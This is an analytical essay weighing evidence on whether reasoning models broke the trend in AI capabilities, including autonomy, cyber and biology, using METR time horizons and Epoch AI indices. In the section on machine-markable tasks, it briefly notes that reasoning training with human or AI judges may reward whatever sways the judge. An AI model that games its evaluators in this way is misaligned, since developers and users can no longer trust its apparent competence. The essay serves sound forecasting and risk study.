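# Whether reasoning models broke the trend in dangerous AI capabilities

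## Reasoning models, dangerous capability tests and what counts as a break

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI (2024) released its first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, as the start of a series "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond". The finished o1 came in December. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) dates it to the 5th, while Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, lists it under the 17th. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, and OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025.

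All four scored well above their predecessors on many tests, including some that measure skills that could help someone cause severe harm, in biology, cyber attacks or long stretches of autonomous work. If the gains continued the earlier trend, developers and governments can keep forecasting from it, but if they broke it, forecasts made before September 2024 are too slow. Researchers disagree about which happened, partly because they define and measure a break differently.

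### How reasoning training differs from pretraining

Pretraining gradually adjusts a model's parameters so that it better predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. This produces the base model. For years, developers improved base models mainly by scaling up pretraining, with more text, more parameters and more compute (the amount of calculation).

Reasoning training starts from a base model and gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, each a chain of thought followed by an answer. The program marks the attempts, and training then makes those that ended in a right answer more probable and the others less probable. Slides from the Stanford course CS224R (2026) describe this process for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, which produced 16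 outputs per question and whose accuracy and response length rose together during training. The method doesn't need human-written reasoning for the model to copy, but it does need problems with checkable answers. These are plentiful in maths and programming but not in much of laboratory biology, which is a reason to expect uneven gains across the dangerous domains.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy on AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more compute for answering each question. OpenAI added that the limits on scaling this method differ substantially from those on pretraining. Both sides of the dispute can cite these findings, because using compute in these ways might have started a new trend or continued the old one.

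Longer thinking takes more compute because a language model produces text one token at a time, and every token requires another pass through the network. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore needs very roughly a hundred times the compute of a 100-token reply, and repeated attempts multiply that further. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. A score now depends on the token budget (how much text the model may process and generate) as well as on the model, and a comparison that ignores the budget can make a gain look larger or smaller than it is. The developer Willison (2024) made a similar point on the day of release in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought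 models*, writing that o1 was not simply the next step up from GPT-4o, because it traded cost and performance for better reasoning.

The label "reasoning model" also covers more than one change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months. A break in late 2024 would coincide with reasoning models, but the timing alone would not show which of these changes caused it.

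### What the tests ask a model to do

Biology tests mostly ask a model questions, such as why a virus culture failed, which step is missing from a laboratory protocol, or how to plan a procedure with many stages. Evaluators compare its answers with specialists' answers. Cyber tests give the model a computer and a target. In a "capture the flag" exercise, it must exploit a security flaw to reach a hidden piece of text, and in larger exercises it must work through a simulated network. In autonomy tests, the model must complete a piece of software or research work without help. Many developers have committed to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their safety policies require stronger safeguards, and they use results like these to help decide whether a model has reached one.

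General exams are a poor substitute for dangerous capability tests because they don't measure whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. OpenAI's launch results for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, show o1-preview beating GPT-4o by 89.4% to 59.5% in physics but by only 65.9% to 61.6% in biology, with one attempt per question. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, the later o1 scored lower in biology than o1-preview, 68.4% against 73.7%, so a few points either way mean little, and only the physics gain looks like a leap.

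### The time horizon

For autonomy the usual yardstick is the time horizon. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced it, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the procedure. They collected 170 tasks, most of them software work. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. Skilled people did most of the tasks against the clock. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers then fitted this curve to each model's results:

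p = σ(β(log2 h − log2 t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's horizon. β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

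For a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, the difference of logarithms on a 15-minute task is 2, so p = σ(1.2), about 77%. On a four-hour task the difference is −2 and p is about 23%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five, of only 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so 0.6 is a realistic value for β. None of these figures refers to how long the AI itself works, and a model might finish a "four-hour" task in ten minutes.

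To see a trend, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height. If the points fall on a straight line, then log2 h = a + d/T, where h is the horizon, d is the release date in months, and a and T are constants. This gives h = 2^a × 2^(d/T), so the horizon grows exponentially, doubling every T months. With a doubling time of seven months, close to the long-run value that Kwa and colleagues fitted, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year. This pattern isn't built into the method, because release dates play no part in estimating any model's horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

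### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon mostly covers software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader. It gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from results on 41 benchmarks using item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, fits a statistical model that places the ability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. When several models have taken the same two benchmarks, their results show which is harder, and a model earns a higher ECI by doing well on harder benchmarks.

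The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The scale is meant to be linear, so steady progress appears as a straight line without taking logarithms. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. But the ECI estimates general performance on benchmarks, so a jump in it is at most indirect evidence about dangerous skills.

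### Four patterns

Suppose the best time horizon doubled every six months before the first reasoning model, and this trend predicted a horizon of 16 minutes on the day that model was released. The invented figures below show the best horizon, in minutes, under four possible histories.

| Pattern | Release day | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Jump | 32 | 64 | 128 |
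| Change of slope | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Jump and change of slope | 32 | 128 | 512 |

With no break, the reasoning model falls on the earlier trend and its successors improve at the old rate. A jump is a one-time rise above the earlier trend. In the table, the horizon starts at twice its expected value and stays at twice that value, because it still doubles every six months. A change of slope is a lasting rise or fall in the rate of progress. In the table, the horizon is still on trend on release day but doubles every three months from then on, so release day is the breakpoint, the date at which the fitted trend changes. The last row combines a jump with a change of slope.

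The jump and the change of slope both give 64 minutes six months after release. That result alone can't distinguish a single burst of progress from a permanently faster pace, though the two imply very different forecasts. They give different figures only for later models, so results from 2025 and 2026 matter more to the question than o1-preview's launch scores.

### Months of progress

A doubling is a large gain if doublings used to take a year and a small one if they took a month. To put jumps on one footing, convert them into the time the earlier trend would have needed:

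months of progress = (observed doublings − expected doublings) × earlier doubling time

If an older model has an 8-minute horizon and a new one, six months later, has a 32-minute horizon, the horizon has doubled twice. At the earlier pace of six months per doubling, it would have doubled once, so the new model is (2 − 1) × 6 = 6 months ahead of trend. Under a pure jump, this number stays the same for every later model. In the table's third row, it is 0 on release day, 6 after half a year and 12 after a full year, and this steady growth indicates a changed slope.

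Both inputs are open to choice. If the earlier doubling time were eight months instead of six, the same pair of models would give (2 − 0.75) × 8 = 10 months. If the comparison model (the earlier model used to measure the gain) had a horizon of 4 minutes instead of 8, the result with a six-month doubling time would be 12 months.

With real scores, too, the size of the lead depends on the baseline. On the ECI, the lead in years is the number of surplus points divided by the earlier yearly gain. Epoch AI scores o1-preview at 135.8. Epoch AI's fitted line for non-reasoning models rises about 6.4 points a year and was at 132.6 on the day o1-preview was released, which puts o1-preview about six months ahead. The lead is about eight months when measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released twelve weeks earlier, and about eleven when measured from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Even the six-month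 lead is uncertain, because the bottom of o1-preview's 90% confidence interval, 132.2, is just below the line.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* had already used years of progress at previous rates to look for sudden leaps in the history of technology. One of its cases shows that the number of leaps found can depend on the curve assumed for earlier progress. In the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, the researchers counted eleven leaps of ten to a hundred years when they assumed linear or exponential growth. When they extrapolated from a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential, they found none of more than ten years in the same data.

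Another problem with time horizons is that the formula treats all doublings as equal. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard METR's current set of 228 tasks is for AI models, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes, so a count of months that starts from GPT-4 includes some of these easier doublings.

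Epoch AI argues that reasoning models broke the trend, with a one-time jump and then faster progress afterwards. On the continued-scaling view, reasoning training was the latest way of turning compute into ability and kept progress roughly on its existing curve. This view is based on the single exponential that Kwa and colleagues fitted to models from 2019 to 2025. Ge and colleagues propose instead that reasoning was a separate technology whose contribution rises quickly and then levels off, which would make the gains a temporary surge unless another breakthrough follows.

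## The case that reasoning models broke the trend

The claim that reasoning models broke the trend has three premises:

- Reasoning training opened a new way to turn compute into ability, in addition to larger pretraining runs.
- Ability then rose above the line that earlier models had followed.
- The faster rate of progress lasted.

Without the last premise, the claim shrinks to a jump, and a forecaster could correct for it by moving the old line upwards.

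### More ability for little extra training compute

OpenAI's early evidence for a new method was that o1's exam accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning, but this covered only one maths exam and came from the company selling the model. DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, which it had released 25 days earlier. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7 on the ECI, and the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. Before reasoning models, the best score took about a year to rise by that much.

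The extra training took relatively little compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes estimates of about 3.4 × 10^24 calculations for training V3 and 4.0 × 10^24 for R1, an increase of 18%. That increase brought a year of progress, whereas developers usually multiply pretraining compute several times between generations. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has a similar gap in scores. Epoch AI lists two versions under the same date in July 2025, and the one that writes out its reasoning scores 144.8, against 139.0 for the one that answers directly.

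Pairs like these isolate the effect of reasoning training better than a trend line can, though they overstate it a little. R1 also uses far more compute on each answer, which the training totals leave out. Some of the gain was possible without long chains of thought. DeepSeek's March 2025 revision of V3 still answered directly but scored 137.1, gaining 4 of the 6.6 points. The step from V3 to R1 was smaller on METR's software tasks. In the data Epoch AI used, the 50% time horizon rose from about 18 minutes to about 27, a little over half a doubling, with wide and overlapping margins of error.

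### Four metrics and eight curves

The other premises are about trends, and Epoch AI examined them in April 2026 with four capability metrics:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- a maths index, which combines results from several benchmarks, from school competition problems to the much harder FrontierMath
- an index of WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

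The researchers built the maths index with item response theory, the technique behind the ECI. They assumed that a model answers a question correctly with probability

p = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success changes with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit above, it has a 73% chance if a is 1 and a 95% chance if a is 3. The fit finds the values that best match the actual right and wrong answers, and Epoch AI then rescaled the abilities to match the ECI.

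Epoch AI first rescaled every WeirdML accuracy so that the guessing rate became 0 and the ceiling became 1, because a model can score above zero by guessing and some tasks have a ceiling below 100%. For example, if guessing gives 20% and the ceiling is 90%, a raw accuracy of 55% becomes 0.5.

The researchers then fitted eight curves to each metric. In the formulas below, y is the metric, t is the number of years since the first data point, and the other letters are constants.

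| Curve | Formula | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | The rate is constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a breakpoint | The rate changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
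| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The rate becomes infinite at a finite date |

For the time horizon, y is already a logarithm, so any of the accelerating curves means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

A curve with more constants can always fit past data more closely, so a close fit proves little. Epoch AI instead judged the curves by how well they predicted the scores of later models. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of the models that followed, and measured the error. They then added one more model to the fit and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the data, a procedure called expanding-window cross-validation.

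Epoch AI measured forecast error as the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss. Misses of 1, 2 and 2 points, for example, give an error of √3, or about 1.7 points. It computed this error for the next model alone and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, having chosen six months in advance as the main measure. A longer window would have been a harder test of forecasting, but the data cover too few years to include many.

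Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies now release models more often, and having more recent data points can look like faster progress. One version kept only the models that beat every earlier model. Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every calendar day a value, either by carrying the record forward until a new model beat it or by drawing a straight line from one record to the next.

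Last, the researchers tested how well each winning curve held up by repeating the comparison without single data points or without a tenth of the days. They added any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these reruns to the set of best performers. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test.

### Three breaks and one straight line

The reasoning split was the best-performing curve overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models had a one-off jump, then a slope two to three times as steep as that of other models. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with all four ways of preparing the data.

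On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. One is that the benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't targeted. If so, the lack of acceleration is real and shows a limit to what reasoning training improved. The other is that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reveal a break even if one happened. The first WeirdML forecast used data up to January 2025, four months after o1-preview, so none of the forecasts began before reasoning models. The result is therefore weak evidence against a break, though it does show that the speed-up wasn't visible on every benchmark.

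An independent check supports the time-horizon result. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes removing a random fifth of METR's data points a few thousand times and comparing how well a single line and a broken line fit the rest each time. The broken line clearly did better on BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters. The post adds that the break could still be an artefact of METR's method.

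Cross-validation can't remove hindsight from the choice of which curves to test. In 2026, when everybody knew that reasoning models had done well, Epoch AI included a curve that separates them from other models. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reason to propose that curve, so its good predictions are somewhat less impressive than those of a curve that anyone might have proposed then.

### How large the break was and whether it lasted

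Epoch AI updated the ECI part of the analysis with data from 1 September 2026. It fitted one line to the 13 models that had each set a record among reasoning models, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026. That line rises 14 points a year. The line for other models, fitted to 10 record-setters from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises 6.4 points a year. The table uses this older rate to convert the gap between the two lines into months of progress.

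| Date | Reasoning line | Other models' line | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 137.3 | 132.6 | 4.7 | 9 |
| 27 February 2025 | 143.8 | 135.5 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 9 June 2026 | 161.9 | 143.7 (extrapolated) | 18.2 | 34 |

The gap starts well above zero and keeps growing, which is consistent with a jump followed by a steeper trend. If 5 ECI points roughly equal one doubling of METR's time horizon, the time horizon doubled about every nine months at the older rate and doubles about every four months at the newer one.

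The size of the initial jump is the least certain number in the table. OpenAI released two reasoning models on 12 September 2024, and both scored below the reasoning line, o1-mini at 136.6 and o1-preview at 135.8. The line starts higher than either because later models pull it up. Epoch AI drew a band around each line where it expects the next record to fall 90% of the time, and the two bands overlap until the middle of February 2025. The comparison ends two weeks later, because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The 34-month lead in the last row therefore assumes that the older approach would have kept improving at the same pace.

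An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data back to December 2021, found a smaller contrast. The rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, with a 90% interval for the speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times. The fit did not separate reasoning models from others, and its best breakpoint fell before o1-preview came out.

There is better evidence that the faster rate lasted. Epoch AI's reasoning line, fitted to data through June 2026, predicted about 165 to 166 points for September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and it scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The line predicted 168 for that week, with a range of about 164 to 174, so the new record was at the top of that range.

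Some of that surplus may come from the scale itself. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model's score can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds other models and benchmarks, even if the model's own results don't change. Claude Fable 5.1's score was 164 in Lee's article but 166 by late October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A two-point shift would account for a third of Fable 5.2's lead over the line. Even so, ECI scores have kept rising at the faster rate for more than two years, which a brief burst in late 2024 wouldn't have produced.

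Reasoning training may not explain all of the pace of progress in late 2026. In an assessment dated November 2026, METR examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months and called the risk of even faster acceleration significant. If AI systems now help to build their successors faster, part of the pace comes from that feedback.

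### What else changed in late 2024

Epoch AI doesn't treat its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models as clean, because reasoning tokens arrived together with heavier reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. Which of these changes caused the speed-up matters for the forecast. If it was mostly reinforcement learning, progress depends on developers finding more problems to train on and more compute for training. If it was compute per answer, a model's ability depends partly on how much a user is willing to spend, so the same model might be dangerous in the hands of a government and much less so for someone with a small budget. DeepSeek's revised V3, which answers directly, suggests that training mattered a good deal even without long answers, but one pair of models can't show how much each change contributed.

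Other faster-than-linear curves also did well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. If progress followed a quadratic or exponential curve, it was already accelerating before reasoning models, with no break in September 2024. Under the split, the ECI keeps rising by about 14 points a year, whereas under an exponential curve the yearly gain keeps growing. Claude Fable 5.2's score fits the accelerating curves slightly better, but this is one model near the edge of the expected range.

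The agreement between three metrics is also weaker evidence than it looks. The ECI contains mathematics and software benchmarks, so it overlaps with the maths index and tests many of the same skills as METR's tasks. If developers tuned their models to such tests in 2024, all three metrics would have risen together.

### Tasks that a program can mark

Reasoning training relies on checkable answers because a model makes a very large number of attempts, and a program can mark each one almost instantly and very cheaply. Judging a legal strategy or a plan for an experiment takes either paid experts or another AI model. Both can be swayed, so training may reward whatever impresses the judge. Reasoning training should therefore raise ability fastest where a program can mark the answers.

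Epoch AI draws the same conclusion about its own results. The three metrics that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted and where answers are easy to verify automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, similarly points out that METR's measure covers coding tasks, which AI companies focus on more than other work.

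WeirdML complicates the argument because progress on it didn't accelerate, even though its tasks also consist of code and a program marks them. Automatic marking may be necessary for fast gains but not enough. The test may also have to resemble the conditions of training, with tools and room for many steps. Gains have been uneven even within the favoured fields. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI and 164 on the software version, a gap equal to about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

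Epoch AI has also tested models on work that is hard to grade automatically. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI couldn't yet do those jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested newer models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These tests measure how well models do such work, not how quickly they improve, so they can't show whether progress sped up after 2024. They do show that a model can have a record ECI score and still do unsatisfactory work on tasks like these.

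### The weakest premise for dangerous capabilities

For general ability, the first premise has the least support, because nobody has separated the effect of reasoning training from the effects of the changes that came with it. For dangerous capabilities, the weakest premise is that ability rose above the old trend line, because only one of the four metrics in Epoch AI's study, the time horizon, is close to a dangerous capability test, and only for autonomy. None measures cyberattack or biology capabilities.

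The ECI can't fill the gap by itself, because a highly specialised model may receive a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI had to use benchmarks from outside the general index to build a separate index for cyber. The cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can construct exploits (working attacks on a security flaw), according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*.

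The premise is most plausible for cyber and autonomy, because a program can mark a capture-the-flag exercise and most of METR's tasks are software work, so both are close to what developers can train on. But the speed-up may have come at a different time from the one on the ECI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has described an acceleration in cyber capabilities since April 2026, which is 19 months after o1-preview.

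The case for a break is hardest to make in biology. A program can mark a multiple-choice question about a laboratory protocol, but finding out whether a virus culture grew takes a laboratory and often days of waiting, so practical skill is a poor target for reinforcement learning. Consistent with that, o1-preview improved only slightly on GPT-4o on biology questions but improved a lot in physics. Showing a break would also require enough comparable biology scores from before September 2024 to establish the earlier trend, and Epoch AI's evidence doesn't include them.

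## The case that the gains continued existing scaling

The evidence for a break compares reasoning models with models from the two or three years before them, while people who see continuity start the comparison with GPT-2 in 2019. In their view, o1 can be a real advance and still continue the trend if forecasters didn't need a new trend line after it.

### One exponential since 2019

The best evidence for a single trend comes from METR. Kwa and colleagues found a 50% time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, or 11.7 doublings in 74 months. Their regression on release dates gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizon gave 204 days, so the pace was nearly the same at both success rates. When they left out the shortest tasks and fitted only models from 2023 onwards, the trend was about 20% faster, but extending it backwards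 still matched the older scores.

The exponential fit had an R² of at least 0.96, meaning release date accounted for at least 96% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. Kwa and colleagues decided against curves with more parameters because they expected them to overfit with only 11 frontier models. This was sensible in early 2025, but the risk of overfitting is a weaker defence of a single trend now, because Epoch AI's later cross-validation, with more models, still favoured a separate line for reasoning models.

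A jump of several months would also be consistent with the high R². If the models were spread evenly over 11.7 doublings, their standard deviation would be 11.7/√12, or about 3.4 doublings. An R² of 0.96 leaves 4% of the variance unexplained, so a typical model would fall 3.4 × √0.04, or about 0.7 doublings, from the trend line. At 207 days per doubling, that is between four and five months of progress. A six-month jump, the lowest estimate for o1-preview on the ECI, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary scatter.

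In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. METR still described the growth it had measured during 2025 as "consistent with historical trends". It hadn't retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their old estimates with the new ones for later models and got a doubling time of 196 days, the same as on the old tasks. It noted that the new points looked slightly less like a straight line.

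### How different techniques can add up to a straight line

Kwa and colleagues report that the compute used to train the most impressive models grew at least 10,000-fold after GPT-2. That is 13.3 doublings, close to the horizon's 11.7. Developers also had to find ways of turning that compute into useful work. GPT-3 couldn't reliably format a command. GPT-4 could, but in 12 of 31 failed runs that the researchers sampled, it kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with only 2 of 32 for o1. Models had already started to get better at recovering from mistakes with GPT-4o, so in this respect o1 continued an earlier improvement.

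Besides thinking longer, a model can use more compute while it works by comparing several possible actions. METR, for example, ran o1 inside a program that had it propose six commands at each step, score them and carry out the best one.

The invented figures below show how several techniques could combine into steady growth. Each figure is the number of time-horizon doublings that a technique adds in a year.

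| Year | Larger pretraining runs | Training to follow instructions and use tools | Reasoning training and longer thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

METR's line doubles every 207 days, or 1.76 times a year, so these totals would resemble it. Yet in year 6 reasoning supplies most of the progress, and without it growth would fall to 0.7 doublings. A smooth total therefore shows only that the old line would have given the right forecast, not that reasoning training was unimportant.

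The contributions balance like this partly because developers move compute to wherever it improves models most. According to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training (everything after pretraining, including reasoning training) on a smaller model. Compute used for reasoning training can't also go into a bigger pretraining run, so some of the new gains replace gains that pretraining would have produced. But the gains and losses need not be equal. If reasoning training is a much better use of compute than pretraining was, the overall trend should steepen, so the argument needs an estimate of how much better it is.

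### What reasoning training was worth in compute

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) offers one. The researchers asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve, S, that turns the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models into a benchmark score. For a reasoning model that scores s and grew out of a model with pretraining compute C₀, they calculated:

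compute-equivalent gain = S⁻¹(s) / C₀

Here S⁻¹(s) is the compute at which the curve reaches the score s. On GPQA Diamond, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about 9 times. Across several pairs of models and two mathematics benchmarks, estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The researchers think the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

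Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the effect of training from that of longer answers. The two contributed about equally, so each would contribute a factor of about three to a tenfold gain. This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Epoch AI considers plausible but can't confirm.

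Epoch AI thinks the tenfold gain from reasoning models was plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind all these models, and on a par with many earlier post-training improvements, though more general. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, collects three estimates of how fast better algorithms usually cut the compute needed for a given ability. They imply savings of roughly three- to fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes 20 to 27 months.

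Steady yearly rates are averages over uneven progress, so an apparent break can still fit the trend. One tenfold improvement every two years is 3.2-fold a year, about the normal rate. Developers were also increasing training compute by about 2.3- to 4-fold a year, according to the estimates that Kwa and colleagues cite. Together, these give 7- to 16-fold a year, and at that pace a tenfold gain takes 10 to 14 months. OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o, so on these figures o1 was three to seven months ahead of the trend.

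This is the best quantitative argument for continuity, and it still implies a jump about the size of the ordinary scatter around METR's line. The estimates vary widely, from no lead at a compute-equivalent gain of 1 to a lead of almost two years at a gain of 100. The normal pace is also in dispute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the minimum compute needed to reach an existing level of ability may fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, better algorithms alone would deliver a tenfold gain in less than seven months, and o1 would have been no surprise. But the rate applies to catching up with levels that other developers had already reached, which may be much easier than advancing the frontier.

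The conversion also provides no single multiple for dangerous capabilities in areas such as laboratory biology and cyberattacks. Epoch AI measured the gain on science questions and mathematics, where reasoning helps most. About a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement, and one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as large on a mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond.

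### Whether DeepSeek's models were on trend

After DeepSeek's releases alarmed investors in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known argument that a supposed shock was in line with existing trends. His essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, was mainly about US policy on chip exports to China, but he based his case on this claim.

DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quotes Amodei's calculation, which starts from a historical fall of about fourfold a year in the cost of a given level of ability. At that rate, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost three to four times less by early 2025. He judged DeepSeek-V3 to be about twofold behind those models on the scaling curve, so he called a training cost about eight times lower "totally normal". He dated Sonnet's training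 to 9 to 12 months before his essay. At fourfold a year, that gives savings of 2.8- to 4-fold, or 6- to 8-fold after allowing for V3's lower quality, so his eightfold figure is at the top of the range his premises support.

Amodei wrote, in a passage that BGR quotes, that DeepSeek had come close in ability to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. He thought the company was on trend at best. In a passage that Willison excerpted, he wrote that the price of using a model had already fallen tenfold between the original GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the better model.

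Amodei knew firsthand what frontier training costs, but he also ran a competitor and wanted stricter export controls. The larger problem is that his on-trend claim is about V3, which answers without reasoning first. He discussed R1 separately, writing that it added a second phase of training, reinforcement learning, and essentially replicated o1.

According to the essay summary in *Dario Amodei — On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, R1 was much less interesting than V3 from an engineering perspective. This shows that DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI's method, but not whether o1 itself was on trend.

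V3 isn't a clean example of the old approach either. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early version of R1, which it had built on an older base model. Reasoning training may therefore have helped put V3 on the cost curve. This also affects the comparison between V3 and R1, because V3's score already included part of the benefit of reasoning training.

### What the misses from the line look like

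Temporary deviations are consistent with a single long-run trend. If that trend holds, new models should fall both above and below it, and a lead that follows a new technique should shrink as the technique matures.

The table applies this test to METR's estimates on its original tasks. The line starts at GPT-2's 2-second estimate in February 2019 and doubles every 196 days. Starting it elsewhere would shift every row by the same number of months, so the differences between rows matter more than the values themselves.

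| Model | Release | Measured horizon (minutes) | Horizon on the line (minutes) | Months ahead of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 6.5 | −2 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.6 | 15 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | 29 | −11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | October 2024 | 29 | 52 | −5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 | 60 | −4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 96 | 0 |
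| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 143 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 211 | +3 |

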